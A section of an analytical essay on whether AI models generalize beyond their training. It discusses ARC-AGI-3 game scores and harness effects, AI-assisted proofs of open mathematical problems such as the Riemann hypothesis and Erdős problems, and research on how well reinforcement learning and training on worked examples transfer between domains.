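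ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code. In a maze with guards, Astra started with a program for finding its way, then added programs for fighting and for predicting where patrols would go. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Checking a theory this way makes a player much less likely to carry a mistake from one level to the next.

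Several newer models have also done well. The table combines figures from ARC Prize with those that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the foundation's 4 December results.

| Model | Released or tested | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
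| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Many other models remain far behind on the games, including some that, like Inkling 2 Small, do well on the grid puzzles. In October 2026 an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8%.

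Astra needed about half as many actions as the typical person who completed a level, which is evidence against the claim that models need far more experience than people to learn something new. But the comparison doesn't count thinking, and Astra could reason at any length between moves. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses. Astra had also been trained on a large part of the internet before playing, so the games were a tiny part of its total experience.

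### What the harness contributes

The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after each move, so the model can carry forward only what it writes in its reply. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

ARC Prize adopted it after a dispute with OpenAI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official harness. With OpenAI's settings, the model solved all six levels of the paint game, in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported an overall score of 38.3%. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI reported only a tripling, so its comparison was probably based on a different set of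 games, presumably the easier public ones. If so, the 38.3% doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. He said that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair as long as testers reported them along with the cost. This seems right, because the settings give the model no information about the games, and human players can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

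Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort.

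| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra did almost as well with reasoning effort set to "none" as at any other setting. Constantin concludes that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The scores support that, but they don't show that Astra could play without reasoning. At "none", a model can still think in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps for later turns. This may be why Astra did twice as well in that harness at "none" as at "low", where it could reason privately but then lost that reasoning. The runs at "none" were also the most expensive in both harnesses, either because Astra wrote more or because it took more turns.

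A more elaborate harness can make a larger difference. Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. One, from Duke University, let a model use Python to search the record of its earlier moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% in BP35.

TR87 shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send its moves correctly, so the format didn't hold it back. Neither of the two games was among the three that the researchers had worked on, and the harness helped a great deal in one and not at all in the other. These examples therefore don't really support the foundation's further conclusion that the gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. Given the large gain in one game, Opus 4.6 must have been able to learn at least some of these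 games in March, when its official score was 0.5%, but it lacked a good way to use its own experience in the official test.

### Training on similar games

A model can't have memorized the private games, but its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar ones. The foundation tries to avoid rewarding this preparation by testing only general-purpose models. But it can't inspect their training data, and the format has been public since the preview in July 2025.

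The Decoder notes that Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's jump and that it developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. The most specific evidence of preparation comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognized the type of puzzle rather than learned the rules by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

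Greg Kamradt, one of the creators of ARC-AGI-3, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics is a poor test of novelty and that one bad result may be a one-off. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower overall score. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness too, but by much less. He expects progress on interactive games to resemble progress on coding, where developers concentrated on one benchmark after another until models could handle a wide range of work.

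The competition shows how far deliberate preparation can take a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model, compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about the rules a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. The system doesn't train on the test games, so everything it learns about a particular game goes into its prompt or its files. One of its two final entries also used weights adjusted by reinforcement learning, but Frieder attributes the results to many design choices combined.

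In Frieder's system, people supplied the method of experimenting and the model used it to learn each game. Training on similar games could build the same method into the model's weights. The score would then partly reflect the developer's preparation, but it would still be evidence of more than memorization, because the model would have to learn mechanics that were missing from its practice games. Preparation probably isn't enough by itself. Anthropic could presumably have used the same practice games for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5, but Sonnet scored 72.4% in September and Haiku only 2.8% in October.

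Every task in ARC-AGI-3 is a game on a grid, so the benchmark can't show whether a model has learned a general skill of experimenting or can experiment only in turn-based grid games, which would amount to mastering one more domain. If the model could use the same habits to learn an unfamiliar machine or piece of software, that would support the general-skill view.

### What closed games leave out

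The games are also unusually easy to learn from because they are deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player who presses a key once knows what it does there. Outside such games, chance often hides the effect of an action. If a drug cures 60% of patients and a placebo cures 50%, no reasoning about the first patient can reveal the difference, and a trial needs nearly 400 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting it by the usual standards.

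Each game also has a fixed goal, and the player learns at once when a level is complete. A manager who takes over a failing department, by contrast, has to decide what success would mean, wait months for the results, and then work out whether her decisions affected them. She can't undo a decision, and other people keep acting while she thinks.

ARC Prize said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. After Astra's result, it called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalization, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

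Before the launch, Chollet and his colleagues expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. In September, an ARC Prize analysis that Chollet reviewed found that this still held for brute-force methods but not for frontier models, which play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. For games of this kind, it is therefore hard to maintain Chollet's earlier view that models are very poor at recombining what they know to make sense of something new.

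He and his colleagues had also written in January 2026 that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were science fiction. Astra's score doesn't contradict that, since every game has a solution its designers built in. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to devise new ideas instead of applying known ones.

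## Solving research problems nobody had solved

An *open problem* is one that nobody has solved, so a model can't have memorized its answer. During 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, including some of the most famous. This goes beyond the games of ARC-AGI-3, whose designers built in a solution. But a problem can stay open even when every technique needed to solve it has been published, so a model that solves one may still rely heavily on its training data.

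### What a model can retrieve

In a 2026 lecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarize, the mathematician Terence Tao described a range of originality in models' solutions to research problems. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it recombines known results and techniques in a way that would count as real research if a person did it. It can be hard to tell where a given solution falls in this range.

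According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI researchers drew a backlash in October 2025 after advertising mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. The model had found solutions that other people had published years before.

This is less of a risk with famous problems, because specialists would probably know if someone had already solved one. But the solution to a famous problem may still not contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everybody had missed. Experts have to read the proof to tell whether it contains a new idea, and that can take months.

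### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, so that π(100) = 25. A standard formula, Li(x), estimates this number. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is equivalent to the claim that for some constant C the error always satisfies

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x.

For example, there are 455,052,511 primes up to 10 billion, and the estimate is too high by only about 3,100. The weaker *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* allows errors of up to about x^θ, for some fixed θ below 1.

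On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and number theorists have since worked through it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, although number theorists had long expected that one would. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who pioneered some of the proof's techniques with Maksym Radziwiłł, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

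Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The October proof makes a new connection, combining known parts in a way that the people who invented some of those parts hadn't found.

Working with Claude, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the full hypothesis, which he released on November 20. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day, and it passed.

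Nobody can yet say how original this proof is. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to judge whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

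Claude's contribution is also hard to separate from Alpöge's. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do when an expert chooses the direction, and an unfamiliar domain may have no such expert.

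### Yang–Mills theory and uncredited work

In 1954 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a type of theory that physicists now use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), a physics blog post, calls whether the quantum version exists a longstanding problem in mathematical physics. Physicists could calculate with the theory, but no one had shown that a mathematical object with the required properties exists in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that such an object exists.

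Before publishing the proof, OpenAI gave it to a committee of five experts. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports the committee's findings. A computer could confirm that the proof was valid, so the committee focused on whether the formal definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The theorem OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to establish that the object it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

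Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. Readers who can't see which steps came from published papers will tend to overestimate how much the model invented. Still, other physicists had access to the same papers and had not completed the construction, so the missing credits don't make the remaining steps trivial.

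### A test with a denominator

Nobody can work out a success rate from announcements alone, because companies seldom announce failures. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI released AI solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving.

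FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 open problems on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, was designed to fill this gap. The problems come from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed many hundreds. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 of them, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Many are obscure and turn out to be easy once somebody tries them, so Bloom picked those he considered the most interesting and difficult. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

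Each model made one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. They had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, without guidance from the organizers. Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, two older ones from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

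Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of the two problems solved. Astra solved three more when the organizers let it try again with larger budgets and different settings, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
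|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1: sets of numbers with distinct subset sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 74: infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126: primes that divide sums of two numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 548: trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571: growth rates of certain graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

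Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, only about three per problem, and solved none. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so it may have been able to solve some of these problems with more attempts.

The score probably also understates Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The proof took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it depended on a deep result that nobody had translated into Lean.

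By October 29, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, a quarter of the list in about two months, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Bloom had fixed the list beforehand, so nobody can have picked the problems to make AI look good. The 25% isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because it counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and with no limit on cost or attempts.

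### How new the Erdős proofs are

Two of Astra's solutions are simple enough to give an idea of what the model had to come up with. The first concerns problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of them, and a tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture is that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, as long as n is at least k. When k = 3, the only tree is two edges that meet at a point, so the conjecture is that a graph with more than n/2 edges must have two that meet. This case is easy to see, but the general case had gone unproved for 64 years.

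Astra's proof counts the ways to arrange the n points in a row and mark a later point that shares an edge with the first. If the graph has m edges, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways. Astra showed by induction that if the graph doesn't contain the tree, there can be at most (k − 2)n! ways. So

2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!,

which simplifies to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than that must contain the tree. Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard trick that any student of the subject learns. What people had missed was which thing to count.

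In Problem 1, posed in 1931, Erdős asked how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if all their subsets have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before Astra's reached about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes, using linear algebra to build matrices that yield such sets. Bloom later found it more natural to describe the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

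Astra's repeated attempts provide some evidence that it wasn't recalling a solution from its training data. Its four proofs for problem 126 used three distinct arguments, and so did its six disproofs for problem 74. A model that had memorized a solution would more likely have produced the same argument each time. Adamczewski and Bloom based these counts on a superficial examination of the proofs, and they note that whether two proofs are really different can be a matter of opinion.

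They don't claim that the five solutions contain major new ideas. The arguments for problems 74 and 126 are elementary. The proof for problem 571 is the most difficult, and it will take time to work out how it relates to the substantial earlier work on it.

### What new theorems can refute

A model that proves a conjecture specialists failed to prove for 64 years cannot only be returning stored answers or blending neighbouring ones, as the crudest form of the coverage view holds. Someone could still say that the proof lies "between" known techniques, but so do most proofs by human mathematicians. If that counts as interpolation, then interpolation is enough to do successful research in mathematics.

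Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, thinks the Riemann hypothesis ended the argument that AI solves only the few famous problems that happen to suit it. His reason is that people had named this challenge in advance more often than any other (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof also came sooner than forecasters had expected. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Naming the problem in advance rules out a lucky selection after the fact, but it tests how hard a problem the AI can solve, not how far the problem is from the training data.

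The argument for transfer is weakest on how far these results are from existing work. Mathematicians have written about the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if it were true. Many other AI results also continue work that people had well under way. For over a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra then helped reduce it to 186. This is impressive progress, but the literature already contained most of the background.

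Developers also train models heavily on mathematics because computers can check much of it. OpenAI says the model behind the May disproof was general-purpose, not a system trained specifically for mathematics. This is modest evidence for general skills, but OpenAI may still have trained it on a vast number of mathematics problems. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had left mathematics out of the model's reinforcement learning.

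Checking also makes very large searches practical. OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The agents found a case where the equations do break down. Most of the agents could be wrong without spoiling the search, because a wrong proof fails its check. A search this large would be much less useful for finding a way to reorganize a hospital, because people would have to read and judge the 10,000 proposals themselves.

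In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", the move that astonished expert Go players when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo made it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The comparison is apt, but it helps the sceptics. AlphaGo could find a move that no expert expected and still couldn't play anything except Go, so a new result doesn't by itself show that a system can transfer to a new domain.

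Language models aren't confined to one game, so the comparison doesn't prove that their mathematical skill is equally narrow. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Establishing this would require showing that models fail at comparable work outside mathematics and coding. The opposite conclusion would require showing that the ability to find a new proof also helps where there are few papers to draw on. A good experiment would be to invent a branch of mathematics with unfamiliar definitions, so that models had little literature to draw on, but still give them a proof checker. Researchers could then compare the models' progress with that in an equally difficult established branch.

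### Discoveries without a literature or a checker

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This bold forecast excludes fields where neither a computer nor a quick experiment can settle who is right. The most informative discovery would come from a field with neither a large literature nor an automatic check, such as the behaviour of a newly found species of octopus. A model would have to decide what to observe, interpret a few ambiguous recordings, and convince biologists who had no known answer to compare with its conclusions.

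None of the discoveries above comes from such a field. Protein design lies outside mathematics, but it has a large literature and laboratory tests that can show whether a design works. Less had been written about the esoteric programming languages and the ARC-AGI-3 games, but solutions could be checked automatically, and the people who set the tasks already knew they could be solved.

The lack of an example isn't strong evidence that models couldn't make such a discovery, because the available tests would not detect one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that another of its collections of open problems includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify, so that nobody has to read every AI-generated proof. Experts would have to examine a discovery about octopuses, possibly for years, and people might disagree about how much the AI had contributed.

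Some important work in mathematics has no automatic check either. Lean can confirm a proof, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. In an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed to prove it but found a different result about the same function. Anthropic describes this result as an unintended by-product, and two of its mathematicians then examined how it related to earlier work. This is a small sign that a model can find a result nobody asked for, though the result was still in one of the most thoroughly studied parts of mathematics.

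## Training on one domain and testing on another

A more direct test of transfer is to train a model on one field and measure how its scores change in others. The general-skill view predicts gains in the fields left out, while the coverage view predicts hardly any. Nearly all these experiments start from a pretrained model, so a field counts as left out if it is missing from the extra training, even though the pretraining data usually included plenty of law, medicine and code.

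### The transfer ratio

The simplest way to summarize such an experiment is with a *transfer ratio*:

transfer ratio = gain in the untrained field / gain in the trained field.

If the trained field improved, a ratio of 1 means the untrained field improved equally, 0 means it didn't change, and a negative ratio means it got worse.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, used RL to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose by 3.13 percentage points on mathematics tests but fell by 1.81 points on tests of programming and knowledge-based subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The ratio of the change in these other fields to the change in mathematics was about −0.58. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small model, accuracy rose by 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points in the other fields, a ratio of about 0.22.

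In these averages, Hu and colleagues count tests with more problems more heavily. The 1.5-billion-weight model improved on eight of the 12 tests outside mathematics, and most of the average loss seems to come from one set of financial questions, FinBen, where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. If every test counts equally, mathematics gained 2.9 points, the other fields gained about 0.5, and the ratio becomes +0.16. FinBen scores also fell when the researchers trained the model on code or knowledge questions instead, so the drop may have little to do with training on mathematics.

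The individual changes were much larger for Llama. After the mathematics training, its accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, but its accuracy on the Python exercises in MBPP fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. The MedQA gain probably came from learning to reason before choosing an answer, or to state the choice in a form the grading software could read, since mathematics problems can't have taught it that much medicine.

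### Mathematics, code and knowledge

Hu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, code and knowledge questions. None of the three resulting models improved significantly overall on the fields left out of its training. Mathematics training did help with code, raising accuracy on MBPP from 47.4% to 51.4%. Code training did less for mathematics, and accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems fell from 74.7% to 70.0%. Neither helped with the knowledge-heavy subjects. The researchers conclude that gains carry over between fields that require similar kinds of reasoning.

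After training on knowledge questions, the model improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge questions, so a transfer ratio would be meaningless. Hu and colleagues suggest that the looser reasoning in fields like law includes the stricter kind that mathematics needs. This explanation is hard to accept because the training didn't improve the looser kind.

They also compared 18 published models with the same models before RL. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.19 elsewhere, but a few extreme cases strongly affect these averages. One coding model appeared to transfer almost perfectly, gaining 25.0 points on code and 24.3 on everything else, but much of its gain probably came from learning to give usable answers. Before RL, it had scored 4.3% on TabFact, a test of whether claims about tables are true or false. Guessing would get about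 half of these right, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer.

### Reinforcement learning and worked examples

A developer can also train a model to imitate worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this with RL in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using the same mathematics problems and the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one model to imitate correct solutions by a larger Qwen model and another with RL that rewarded correct final answers. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

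| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| After worked examples | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |

The other reasoning tests covered science, programming, planning and medicine. The last column covers other language tasks, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. RL has a transfer ratio of about 0.80 for other reasoning and 0.29 for other language tasks. Training on worked examples has ratios of about 0.69 and −1.11, so the other language tasks lost more than mathematics gained.

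About two thirds of RL's gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, ACPBench. Both methods raised the ACPBench score sharply, from 10.7% to 65.4% with RL and to 68.6% with worked examples, so the base model may have had trouble with the answer format. Without ACPBench, the ratio for other reasoning is about 0.36 for RL and only 0.04 for worked examples. RL still raised accuracy from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming problems, but it added only 2.6 points on the medical exam.

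These gains are much larger than those Hu and colleagues found, perhaps because the two studies started from different kinds of models. Huan and colleagues used a base model, which had much to learn about answering questions. Hu and colleagues used a small reasoning model that had already been trained on a much stronger model's solutions, and further RL raised even its mathematics score by only about three points.

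RL may do less damage than training on worked examples because it trains the model on its own attempts. The model becomes more likely to produce successful attempts, and otherwise writes much as before. Worked examples from another model also teach it that model's style. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the probabilities of the model's next words much less than worked examples did. On mathematics problems, the words RL affected most included "But" and "So", which suggests that it mainly changed how the model connected its steps.

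The losses from worked examples may also be less serious than they look. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up claims, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. A model that had only lost this ability should still get more than 2.3% right by chance, so this one had probably stopped answering in the expected way.

Later studies agree that RL does less harm than training on worked examples, but they do not agree that its gains reliably carry over. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that training on mathematics alone produced limited gains outside mathematics, even with RL. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) trained models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding programming problems to the Qwen3 model's training improved its programming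 but did not help on every other task. Whether a skill carries over therefore depends on the model as well as on the fields used for training and testing.

Mathematics may be an unusually good domain to train on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on one domain at a time and tested each on the others. Only training on mathematics improved performance in every other domain. Performance on SQL database queries improved the least from training on other domains.

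### Exercises with no subject matter

Mathematics problems contain facts as well as reasoning, so a gain in another domain after training on them could come from either. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, used exercises that contain almost no facts about the world. For *deduction*, a model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. For *induction*, it had to continue a sequence of numbers. For *abduction*, or reasoning from a result back to a possible explanation, it had to work out which facts would make a conclusion true.

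The researchers trained two models with 8 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on worked solutions to these exercises. They then tested the models on ordinary language tasks, such as solving detective puzzles and checking claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. The largest gain was 14.60 points, and training on deduction gave the best average results for both models. The general-skill view predicts this kind of transfer, since the logical formulas share no subject matter with the detective puzzles.

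But 14.60 points is the best of many results. Cao and colleagues trained 64 models, one for each combination of two starting models, two sources of solutions, four sets of exercises and four training methods. On a test that asks for the most likely explanation of an event, 50 of the 64 scored higher than the original model they were trained from. Only 18 did on WinoWhy, which asks whether a reason for an answer is plausible. When Qwen3-8B learned from Llama's solutions, it usually got worse even at the logical exercises themselves.

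Training on the type of reasoning a task requires also didn't always help most. Detective puzzles call for abduction, but abduction exercises were the least useful training set for them. The best Qwen model trained on abduction scored 38.57%, against 44.50% for the best one trained on deduction. Cao and colleagues think this is because abduction is harder to learn.

### Whether RL adds ability

RL on mathematics might raise a model's scores in medicine without teaching it anything new, if the model could already answer the questions, but unreliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve. They tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem.

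They use a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Testers collect n attempts at a problem, count the number c that are right, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. For example, if one of four attempts is right, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 0.5. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

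Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. Training raised the share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 69.1% to 63.9%. The same base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. A version that other researchers had trained with RL solved 19, all among those 23.

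Both changes can happen at once. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 45%, while its average pass@256 drops from nearly 100% to 50%.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it answered correctly, and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Their evidence that RL reduces ability is weaker, because the drop to 63.9% came only after long training, and three of the six RL methods they compared left pass@256 the same or slightly higher.

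They also set a very generous standard for what a model can already do. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@256 of about 92%. Someone who can't check the answers would have no use for that model, but could use one that is right nine times out of ten. So even if RL only makes existing abilities reliable, it could be responsible for most of what users notice.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026) challenges the conclusion by tracking individual problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RL, including some from a benchmark outside the training data. Other problems became unsolvable, so the overall score hid these gains. However, a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may already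 have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a position between the two. It argues that RL makes individual steps more accurate, which lets the model complete long solutions that it almost never could before. Because errors compound, raising accuracy from 70% to 95% per step would raise the chance of completing a 20-step solution from about 0.08% to about 36%, even though the model would have learned no new kind of step. Yuan and colleagues' experiments, which taught a model to chain text functions, suggest that RL can also teach a model to combine steps.

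Researchers who study the models' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) identified 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was negligible early in RL and clear by the end, and interprets this as evidence that RL builds something new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that RL changed models' final output but not how they represent errors in arithmetic. The two results are compatible, because a model could develop new ways of reasoning without getting better at detecting its own errors.

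A result from chat training makes it more plausible that RL often brings out abilities a model already has. *Where and What to Reward?* (May 2026) used RL to train small models on ordinary chat prompts, with another model judging the replies. The small models improved at mathematics and code almost as much as models trained by RL on mathematics. Chat training is unlikely to have taught them much algebra, so they probably knew it from pretraining and learned to use it better.

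Transfer from checkable tasks to open-ended writing was weaker. When a program checked the answers, open-ended writing improved only up to a point, whatever the prompts. Further gains required a model as the judge, and they were larger when the prompts were more open-ended. This is evidence against Amodei's claim that models generalize substantially from checkable tasks to others, at least for models of this size. It also suggests that developers who want to improve open-ended writing, such as wedding speeches, will need a way to grade it.

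Training on worked examples can apparently teach a model things that RL often doesn't. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. A developer may therefore have to choose between worked examples, which teach more, and RL, which damages the model less.

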